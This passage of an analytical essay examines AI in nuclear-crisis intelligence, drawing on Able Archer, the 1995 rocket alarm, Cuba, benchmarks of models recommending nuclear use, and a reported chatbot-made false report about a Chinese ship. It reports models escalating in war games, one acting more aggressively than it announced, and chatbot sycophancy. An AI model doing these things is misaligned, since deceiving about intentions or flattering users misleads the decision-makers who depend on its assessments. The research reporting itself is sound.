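On 7 November 1983, NATO began Able Archer, a command exercise in which staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. NATO had held such exercises before, but this one had new features that matched items in the RYAN catalogue. Schaefer and colleagues list a new message format for nuclear orders, staff in protective suits moving to an alternate headquarters, and the earlier arrival of about 16,000 American troops on radio-silent flights. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. There had been no such alert. The telegrams implied that a countdown to a first strike was one of several possible explanations.

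The Soviet response was ambiguous too. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that Soviet forces took steps previously seen only in real crises, including putting air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. American analysts could interpret this and other Soviet behaviour as propaganda against new American missiles, a product of a power struggle in Moscow, or real fear of a first strike. In two 1984 estimates, the US intelligence agencies favoured the propaganda explanation and wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict.

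The board concluded in 1990 that the fear had probably been real and that the agencies had been far too confident. It wanted estimates to set out every major interpretation and weigh both how likely it was to be correct and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. An analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation, but ignoring real fear would have been much more dangerous than taking propaganda too seriously. During the exercise, American officers saw the Soviet alert and chose not to raise their own alert level. The board thought they were right, but said they had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what the Soviet alert might mean.

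Software could help with what the board asked for by keeping all three interpretations in view, working out what each predicted, and showing how the answer changed with the assumptions. Participants in the workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe found that AI sometimes exposed hidden assumptions or led them to consider more alternatives, but at other times made them certain too soon. The agencies in 1984 reached their overconfident conclusion without AI, so keeping AI out of intelligence analysis would not prevent such mistakes.

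Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that the Warsaw Pact observed Able Archer calmly. The Stasi files give his argument some support. In a record dated the day the exercise began, a senior KGB official said that work on RYAN continued but that there had been no central decisions yet. The KGB set up its 50-officer coordinating division only in July 1984, and East Germany did not begin collecting in earnest until 1985.

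In contrast, the National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents that it regards as proof that worries about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. These documents do not contradict Miles on every point, since leaders could have feared war without a working system to detect it. Fischer takes the middle position that the fear was genuine but Soviet leaders were not "shaking in their boots". No RYAN report from November 1983 has surfaced, so nobody can check what the watchers told Moscow about the exercise.

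The evidence that Soviet leaders feared an attack is much stronger than the evidence that any of them came close to ordering one. But someone building a training set for an AI would have to give the Soviet alert a single label, and people who have studied the alert for decades would disagree about whether it should be fear, routine caution or something else.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula correctly detected it. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site, and it was climbing towards an altitude of about 1,500 kilometres.

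The radar crew did not know what the rocket was for. According to PBS Frontline's *a close call*, they saw it separate into several sections, and a Trident missile from an American submarine in those waters could have reached the Russian mainland in ten minutes. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains that the rocket's path also suggested a warhead meant to explode high in the atmosphere, which could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. A low missile count had reassured Petrov, but it was less reassuring in 1995 because a single missile fitted a known idea of how an attack might begin.

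Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice most likely never reached the radar operators and may not have reached the warning command centre either (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

Accounts of what followed disagree on whether the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and on whether it could have led to a launch. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time to talk to his commanders and track the rocket. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) sets out conflicting views of the danger. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control expert, wrote that a global nuclear war had almost started by mistake. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a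 Russian defence research institute, saw no danger at all.

Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepts that the system activated the briefcase but says that the alert ended within minutes and reportedly never reached the missile crews. Podvig doubts that the briefcase was activated at all. He has found no disinterested source confirming that any of the briefcases were activated that day, and some evidence that officials showed Yeltsin the next day how his worked. He told Russia Matters that the alarm probably got no further than the command centre of the early-warning forces, and he rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

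Yeltsin also had a reason to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had made Russia's army look weak, and a Russian newspaper suggested at the time that he had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. The warning forces had a reason to make the incident seem important too, because they were trying to avoid a takeover by another branch of the military. But officials who wanted to reassure the public had reason to play it down. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*.

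Podvig's case that a launch was unlikely rests on the standard procedure, which, as in 1983, was to issue a preliminary command and then wait for nuclear explosions. Podvig notes that no account of the incident claims that leaders issued even the preliminary command. This argument does not depend on the briefcase and is stronger than Pry's, which relies on Yeltsin having opened it under a real threat and with a decision to make at once. However, Podvig's argument assumes that leaders would have followed the procedure, and since 2020 Russia's published nuclear doctrine has explicitly allowed a launch on reliable warning of incoming missiles.

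The officers eventually dismissed the threat without learning what the rocket was for, because radar showed that it was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and not towards Russia. Tracking can't rule out a threat from a missile dispersal in the same way, since the launchers may sit in the forest for weeks without any sign of why they are there.

It also helped that the rocket flew at a calm time. Podvig thinks operators could dismiss past alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis.

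Software could have helped in 1995 by matching the radar track to the Norwegian announcement, which would not have required judging anyone's intentions. But someone would have had to give the software that announcement, which probably never reached the people who needed it.

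## Cultural and political context in AI assessments

Context is background knowledge that changes what a signal means without changing the signal itself. Norway's launch notice, for example, would have done this for the track on the Russian radar screen.

### What context adds

Interpreting a threat can require knowing its intended audience. North Korea sometimes publishes a threat through its foreign-facing news agency but leaves it out of the newspapers its own citizens read. Analysts take this as a clue that the government wants room to back down later.

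Some terms are also ambiguous without context. Chinese strategists use *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence", both for discouraging an opponent from acting and for pressuring one to act, which English-speaking strategists call compellence. A reader of a translated speech may therefore miss a demand if the translator chose "deterrence", or see one that the speaker did not make if the translator chose "coercion".

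An analyst also has to know what is normal for an adversary and what domestic pressures its leader faces. The new message format used in Able Archer could alarm only someone who knew the old one. A leader who has promised voters or generals a victory may need to sound tough while looking for a way out.

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio depends on context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government planning an attack would issue a nuclear threat in any given month with a probability of 0.8. Without such a plan, the probability is also 0.8 in March, when its rival holds an annual exercise, but only 0.1 in October. The likelihood ratio in March is therefore 1, so a threat that month is no evidence of a planned attack. In October the ratio is 8, and the same words would raise a 1% chance of attack to about 7%. Software that analyses only the wording would assess the threat identically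 in both months.

### Two readings of Khrushchev

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day Moscow radio broadcast a message that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Recordings of the White House meetings show that President Kennedy doubted he could still get a deal on the earlier terms. Llewellyn Thompson, who had been ambassador in Moscow until that summer, disagreed. He thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say that he had saved Cuba from an invasion, so the first offer might still be open. Kennedy replied on the terms of that offer, and Khrushchev accepted the following day.

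Besides Thompson's advice, a private assurance also mattered. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. In *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali used Soviet records to argue that Khrushchev had decided to retreat before he heard of the assurance. If they are right, Thompson had judged Khrushchev well.

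Five weeks earlier, knowledge of Soviet habits had misled American analysts. In *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, an estimate of 19 September, the intelligence agencies judged that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles on the island because doing so would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date. The first missiles were already arriving. The analysts said the possibility needed watching, but they treated past behaviour as a rule for what the Soviet Union would do.

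Thompson instead used his experience to work out what one man needed that weekend. Analysts who treat a culture as a fixed script ("the Russians respect only strength") forget that leaders of the same country differ, argue with their colleagues and change their minds. A government can also exploit its reputation by doing something unexpected. Cultural knowledge is more useful for suggesting possible explanations, which analysts can then weigh against new evidence.

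### How software can lose context

Language models learn from text, and far more text is available in some languages than in others. Fluency in a language does not guarantee knowledge of the society that uses it. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found Western cultural bias in models on Arabic-language tasks. A model could translate an Arabic speech correctly and still explain it using American assumptions.

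The language a model works in can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, cast nine models as advisers to a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a board game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game with no risk of retaliation. In one scenario, Alpha was already far ahead and had no need to launch. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching in 40% of English runs, but in no Japanese runs. When neither side was ahead, it recommended launching in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs.

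Touchent then took the scenario where Alpha was far ahead and varied the language of the prompt and the language in which the model had to write its reasoning. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language the model reasoned in affected its advice more than the language of the prompt. However, merely adding an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so the advice depended on more than the choice of language. The effect was also far from universal. In this scenario, the launch rate for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese, but five other models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

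Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries associations from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the evidence is weak. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared once in 8,646 samples of reasoning, and French also reduced Sonnet's launch rate to zero when Alpha was far ahead. Claude also translated the prompts, which may have introduced differences, but translation cannot explain the fall from 93% to 37% because the English prompt was the same in both cases. The experiment shows that an analyst can't assume a model will give the same advice in two languages. It does not show that a model reasoning in Japanese understands Japan better, or that Japanese culture would always lead the country's leaders to show restraint.

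Collecting more foreign-language sources might not remove a national slant. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training on a large body of text. They asked the models to choose between countries in paired scenarios, covering 28 pairs in English, French and Chinese. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted towards their developer's country or region. The model from the French company Mistral favoured France only when the prompt was in French. Such forced choices are much simpler than intelligence analysis, but an agency that checked only its model's initial training text would miss bias introduced in post-training.

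A government can spread propaganda by publishing one claim through hundreds of outlets, and a model may treat the repetition as agreement between sources. Discarding all state media would also be a mistake, because official statements show what a government wants people to believe. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested models with neutral descriptions of disputed historical events alongside American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts. The models favoured particular national narratives, and simple instructions to avoid bias had little effect.

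The most important evidence may be missing from a model's training data. Kennedy's aides kept his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey secret for years, so the public record of 1962 suggested that Khrushchev had backed down in return for a no-invasion pledge alone. A model trained on that record could have learned that firmness works without concessions. More text would not have helped, since nearly all of it repeated the same incomplete story. The promise is now public, but today's training data still lacks any offers that leaders are currently keeping secret.

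An analyst may fill gaps in the evidence by assuming that an adversary thinks as the analyst would, an error known as mirror-imaging. The KGB did this when it looked for signs that the West was preparing for war and based those signs on the Soviet bloc's own preparations. Software can reproduce the error if its designers base its indicators on their own country's behaviour, or if it was trained mostly on text that explains one country's behaviour from another's point of view.

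### Does a country's name change the advice?

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested how seven models treat different countries. They wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions, and asked the models to recommend a course of action.

When the only choices were to use force or not, three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the small version of Llama 3.1) recommended force more than half the time for the United States and Britain. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o generally gave the least escalatory advice. The differences between countries largely held when the researchers used only scenarios common to all five.

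These differences are hard to interpret because a model's recommendation for a country may not reflect what that country is likely to do. A model that advises China against using force may have learned that China tends to avoid it, that China ought to avoid it, or that English-language writers discuss American military action more often. An American analyst who took the advice as a prediction of Chinese behaviour could badly underestimate the danger.

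The same research group followed this with a test about nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

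Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and use ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The rate depended heavily on which state the model was advising. Averaged across models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, the lowest. By comparison, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points for any model.

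The United States received relatively forceful advice in the first benchmark and the advice that least favored nuclear options in the second. The benchmarks used different models and scenarios, but the two results may be compatible because a country with strong conventional forces has less need to threaten nuclear war.

That kind of reasoning could also justify some of the gap between North Korea and the United States, because states have different thresholds for using nuclear weapons and a good adviser would take their doctrines into account. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first against a broad range of threats, while China has pledged not to use them first. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a small sample of answers and found that a quarter of those advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

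But a model could also have learned a caricature of North Korea. The scenarios deliberately left out current alliances, so the country's name was the only cue to much of its political situation. Jensen and colleagues say that their design cannot separate appropriate differences from bias, because the questions have no correct answers and no human experts answered them. Two of the researchers wrote all the scenarios in English, and their national viewpoint may have influenced what they asked.

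Inconsistency is the more immediate problem for anyone using such a model. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might differ. Reducing the randomness in the model's output would make its answers more consistent, but they could still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

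### Models as leaders in simulated crises

Other researchers have let models play out a crisis over many turns. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as decision-makers for fictional countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common overall. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models also failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. That failure may matter more to an intelligence analyst than the aggression.

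Payne's own simulation used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The computer occasionally replaced an action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

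At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Two of those wars happened because an accident pushed an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

The forecasts are more relevant to intelligence work, and Payne found them generally accurate. On a scale where 1,000 meant strategic nuclear war, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The errors included a clear case of mirror-imaging. Once a crisis approached the nuclear level, Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced. GPT-5.2, whose own play in games without a deadline was cautious, attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and overlooked the possibility that it was deliberate.

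The models also made the mistake American analysts made in September 1962. In two games with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike, just before GPT-5.2 launched one. In one of these games, Gemini noted that the restraint might be hiding preparations for a strike but did not change its forecast.

GPT-5.2 appeared in three of these studies, with very different results, so it would be wrong to conclude that a model used as an adviser would recommend nuclear weapons in 95% of crises.

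| Task given to GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Touchent: advise on the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Payne: play a leader with a deadline | Every game |
| Payne: play a leader with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues: recommend one of five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

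The percentages count different things, since a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. Still, the range is too wide to treat any one figure as the model's general tendency. In Touchent's game, the adviser's instructions said that its leaders expected to win, and launching carried no penalty, an omission GPT-5.2 mentioned in one of its explanations. Payne's leaders had assigned personalities, and one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to act. Some of the aggression therefore came from the roles and rules.

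Payne's results for assessment and forecasting apply better to models that advise leaders than his rates of nuclear use do. A model playing a leader has to choose an action and can pursue victory for many turns, whereas a model advising one might only have to explain what the other side is doing, and a person could ask follow-up questions or reject the answer. The assessment and forecasting results suggest that a model can describe a danger correctly and still fail to account for it in its forecast. A leader who received the forecast without the assessment might never see the warning.

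### The case for using models

The strongest argument for using AI here is how much it can read. No analyst can compare Korean newspapers, Russian military journals and Urdu television transcripts overnight, let alone check them against thirty years of earlier statements. A model could find that a threat that seems new has been made every spring, or that an exercise has departed from its usual pattern. Agahi argues that, in a crisis, AI could bring together information that analysts would struggle to process in time. Much of the value would come from finding documents, such as the Norwegian launch notice, for a person to read.

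Models can also produce explanations that a frightened or angry official might not consider. In one of Payne's games, Claude's assessment was that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and Claude de-escalated. American agencies underrated that interpretation in 1984. In another game, Claude's assessment described a dangerous spiral in similar terms, but Claude escalated sharply.

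A model's assessment is also easier to test than a person's. An analyst can replace "North Korea" with "France" in a report, ask the model again, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the analyst can ask which facts about North Korea justify the difference. This test doesn't work on a human colleague who already knows which country the report is about. An analyst could also ask the model for the best case that the adversary is afraid and the best case that it is preparing to attack, then compare the evidence for each. But because both cases would come from the same model, they could omit the same facts, such as a secret offer.

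None of these benchmarks or simulations tested whether a model interprets real ambiguous signals better or worse than country specialists do. Declassified records of past crises could supply test cases, but a model's training data may include how those crises ended, so asking it what Khrushchev wanted would test recall as much as judgement. A fairer test would use recently declassified episodes that were absent from the training data, and give specialists the same documents without telling them the outcome.

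## How an AI-assisted assessment gains authority inside an organisation

A country specialist who asks a model about a North Korean threat can reword the question, look up the documents or ignore the answer. A commander who reads the specialist's report two days later may not know that a model was involved. In between, several people may shorten the assessment, reformat it or build on it, and it can become more convincing even though nobody has learned anything new.

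### How a tentative answer hardens

Suppose a chatbot processes a ship's cargo list and generates a note that some metal tubes could be parts for uranium centrifuges or ordinary industrial pipe. An analyst shortens this to "possible centrifuge parts". An officer compiling a daily summary has one line per item and writes "ship carrying centrifuge parts". Each edit is small and nobody has lied, but the commander now reads one of two possibilities as a fact.

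Intelligence agencies made this mistake long before they used AI. In its 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq, the US Senate intelligence committee described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward their uncertainty. If a conclusion depends on three judgements in a row, each with an 80% chance of being right given the one before, it has about a 51% chance of being right. A reader who sees only the last judgement will think the figure is 80%. The committee also found that the agencies removed caveats when they turned their classified 2002 estimate into a public paper.

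A standard format adds to an assessment's authority. Readers learn that a document with the right headings and markings has usually passed the required checks. Writing such a document also used to take some training, so the format was weak evidence that a trained person had done the work. A language model can produce the format in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the contents.

Readers who cannot see how a report was produced cannot adjust their trust accordingly. Suppose, for illustration, that reports by human analysts are right 95% of the time and reports based on unchecked chatbot answers are right 70% of the time. If a fifth of all reports rest on chatbot answers and readers cannot tell which, the best they can do is give every report a 90% chance of being right, which is far too high for the chatbot-based reports and slightly too low for the others.

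Readers may also count one source twice, for example when two other offices cite the report. AI creates a new way for this to happen. Once the report is in a government database, another chatbot can retrieve it as a source, so an analyst who asks again to double-check may get the first answer back.

### The Chinese ship

A 2026 case appears to have involved several of these steps. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it, relying on anonymous sources, in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published on 18 September.

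In the spring, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which retells CNN's story, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

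The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other" and says commanders treated it as accurate. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake, and called the operation off.

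Some parts of the story have more sources than others, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

| Claim | CNN's sources for it |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
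| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the difference may be small, because internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". It is also unclear whether the chatbot expressed any doubt, who reviewed the report before it went out, and what prompted the late check. The report probably did not disclose the use of AI prominently, since officials found out only when they looked closely.

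Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have called for the agencies' internal watchdogs, the inspectors general, to investigate. Their letter cites public reporting as its basis, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

The news coverage itself shows how details change as a claim is repeated. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the boarding preparations and the airborne aircraft to all four sources instead of two. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the two most dramatic quotations to different people, while Israel National News attributes both to the same person. The one-line summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board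 China ship* (2026) says an analyst misidentified the cargo, whereas the other outlets blame the chatbot. The senators' letter says the Pacific branch distributed the false report, but the news accounts say it only supplied the underlying information. Many articles agree about the ship, but all of them depend on CNN's reporting.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is the weakest part, since it is one person's opinion about what China would have done. A similar mistake in 1993 infuriated China but ended without violence. American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, Saudi inspectors searched it with American experts present and found none. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed search in port, but the *Yinhe* affair shows that such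 a mistake does not have to lead to fighting. It also shows that American intelligence could misjudge a Chinese ship's cargo without using a chatbot.

### Whose error was it?

The analyst made a commission error. It was also automation bias if the analyst had a fair chance to find evidence against the chatbot's answer. The analyst had the intelligence about the manifest, and officials later found the mistake by looking more closely, which suggests that such evidence existed. A finding that could send armed troops onto a Chinese ship also deserved much more checking than a routine one. But if the manifest was vague or the intercepted signals were misleading, a careful person working without the chatbot might have reached the same conclusion. The error was most likely automation bias, though the public evidence does not prove it.

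Other research makes this reading more plausible. Defense One (2026) describes work from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They sometimes went along with an answer they knew was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN that AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster, and that several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. The remark about younger analysts is an impression rather than a measurement, and the earlier studies of pilots and radiologists disagreed about whether experience helps. Time pressure matters even when analysts don't trust the tools much, because an analyst who has no time to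 check an answer may send it out anyway.

The commanders made a different error. If the report did not mention the chatbot, they thought they were trusting a human analyst, so they could not have been placing too much trust in a machine. Their trust may even have been reasonable, if reports in that format had usually been right. The organisation had let a chatbot's answer reach them in a format they trusted because of analysts' past work. Persuading commanders to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped, because they did not know the report came from AI.

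Someone did check in time, which is evidence in the organisation's favour. A planned boarding probably attracts more scrutiny than a paragraph in a daily summary, so the most dangerous errors may also be the most likely to be caught. But this uneven scrutiny also makes it hard to know how many errors remain. A false report that leads to no operation might stay in a database for years and shape what analysts believe about China because no one has a reason to look at it again.

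### The school at Minab

In late February 2026, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Estimates of the number killed range from about 120 children to nearly 200 children and adults. The senators' letter lists both the strike and the ship case as possible AI failures, but the evidence that AI played a role is much weaker for the strike.

Outdated information is the better-supported cause of the Iran school strike. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had built the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. That data could have misled a human planner as easily as a computer. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame people rather than AI.

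Accounts differ on what happened to the information that might have prevented the strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, investigators found that an intelligence analyst's note had gone unnoticed and that computer systems had failed to share data. CNN reported that commanders had disregarded a warning about badly outdated intelligence, according to a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). Software that connected the systems might have helped if, as in the first account, the doubt never reached the people who needed it, but better software would have made little difference if commanders knew of the warning and went ahead.

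AI could still have contributed indirectly, by increasing the number of targets people had to check. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports, citing sources familiar with US operations, that AI tools flagged potential targets for commanders during the war. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the military's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 179 data feeds, went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained language models. At 5,000 a day, a hundred people working eight-hour shifts would have less than ten minutes for each target. Manson argues that this speed is eroding the ability to cross-check. However, nobody has publicly established that AI selected the school, or whether a person verified the target.

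### Trusting AI only when it agrees

The analyst and the commanders seem to have accepted a wrong answer because of where it came from, or appeared to come from. Groups that already have an opinion may treat an AI differently. In the European Leadership Network workshop, participants trusted the AI mainly when it agreed with them. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one of them said, according to Pogrebna and Paul.

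This selective trust has different effects from trusting an AI too much in every case. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. Before it reports, one commander puts the chance of an attack at 70% and another puts it at 30%. The table shows each commander's updated estimate, calculated with Bayes' rule.

| AI's answer | How the commanders treat it | Commander who started at 70% | Commander who started at 30% |
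|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | As 80% reliable, which is correct | 90% | 63% |
| Attack | As 99% reliable | Over 99% | 98% |
| Attack | As 80% reliable, but only if it agrees with them | 90% | 30% |
| No attack | As 80% reliable, which is correct | 37% | 10% |
| No attack | As 99% reliable | 2% | Under 1% |
| No attack | As 80% reliable, but only if it agrees with them | 70% | 10% |

Commanders who all trust the AI too much end up almost agreeing with each other, so when it is wrong, they are all wrong. Commanders who trust it only when it agrees with them move further apart, from 40 percentage points to 60, whichever answer it gives. A more accurate AI would make uniform over-trust less harmful, but it would not correct a commander who ignores it whenever it disagrees.

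Selective trust is also hard to detect in experiments like the aircraft task, which counted how often people changed their answers. Someone whose confidence rises after the AI agrees does not change their answer, so the count misses the effect. Averages can also mislead, because a group that always accepts advice matching its members' views and rejects the rest could appear to have moderate, healthy trust in the AI.

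A commander with strong evidence of her own should doubt an AI assessment that contradicts it. But she makes a mistake if she rejects the assessment merely because she dislikes its conclusion, or if she counts its agreement as new evidence when it is based on the same reports she has read.

Chatbots' agreement is even less informative if they tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A February 2026 Princeton paper found that this behaviour gives people false confidence and isolates them within their existing biases, according to Defense One. If a chatbot would have supported the commander's view whether the view was right or wrong, its support has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change her confidence in it. Even an AI that never flattered users could strengthen their existing views, because they would remember the times it agreed. Sycophancy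 would add to this effect by making agreement more frequent.

One workshop participant also worried that a confident AI forecast of a low chance of conflict could tempt leaders to take bigger risks. Others said that people who lacked confidence in their own judgement might use the AI as a crutch, so one officer might trust the tool selectively while another relied on it too much.

### Why the workshop is weak evidence

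Each group went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times.

| Round | What the group worked with |
|---|---|
| 1 | Diplomatic options, intelligence updates and discussion, without disruptive technologies |
| 2 | The same crisis with AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption |
| 3 | The conditions of round 2, plus AI warnings about points where bias might enter |

Using the same crisis in every round makes the rounds easier to compare, but groups knew the story by the second round and had practised it twice by the third. If they did better in round 3, the warnings might have helped, or the groups might have learned the scenario. Giving different groups the rounds in different orders would have helped to separate these explanations. Pogrebna and Paul give no number of participants and no statistics, so readers cannot tell how large any change was.

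The three rounds also did not test selective trust. To do that, the organisers would have needed to record what each group believed, show some groups an AI assessment that agreed with their view and others one that disagreed, and measure how much each group's view changed. Instead, they invited participants to look for bias and reflect on it, which probably made participants more likely to report it. The participants were also advisers, researchers, technology developers and policy specialists, not officers who would handle a real warning.

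Selective trust is still plausible, because confirmation bias is one of the better-established findings in psychology. The workshop suggests how selective trust might look in a group using an AI, but not how common or strong it would be.

### Deference to rank and to the group

An officer who doubts an AI assessment may keep quiet if a superior has accepted it. Workshop participants noticed that groups deferred to people who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise. They also found that a provisional consensus was hard to reopen, because objecting was socially difficult when everyone else wanted to move on. This did not happen in every group, and many argued actively.

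The best-known account of such silence is *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), in which the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups can value agreement so highly that members stop examining alternatives. One of his main examples was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who opposed the plan, later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings. But Janis looked for the pattern in famous failures he had chosen, and later laboratory tests gave his theory only mixed support. In 1998 the psychologist Roderick Kramer reviewed newer records and argued that President Kennedy's political calculations explained the Bay of Pigs better than pressure to agree did.

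Evidence about the effect of rank is more concrete in aviation. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which crews had made mistakes, and found that in 31 of them crew members had failed to monitor or challenge an error adequately. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying roughly equally. One explanation is that first officers find it harder to correct captains than the reverse. The board studied only accidents, so its figures do not show how often junior officers speak up successfully.

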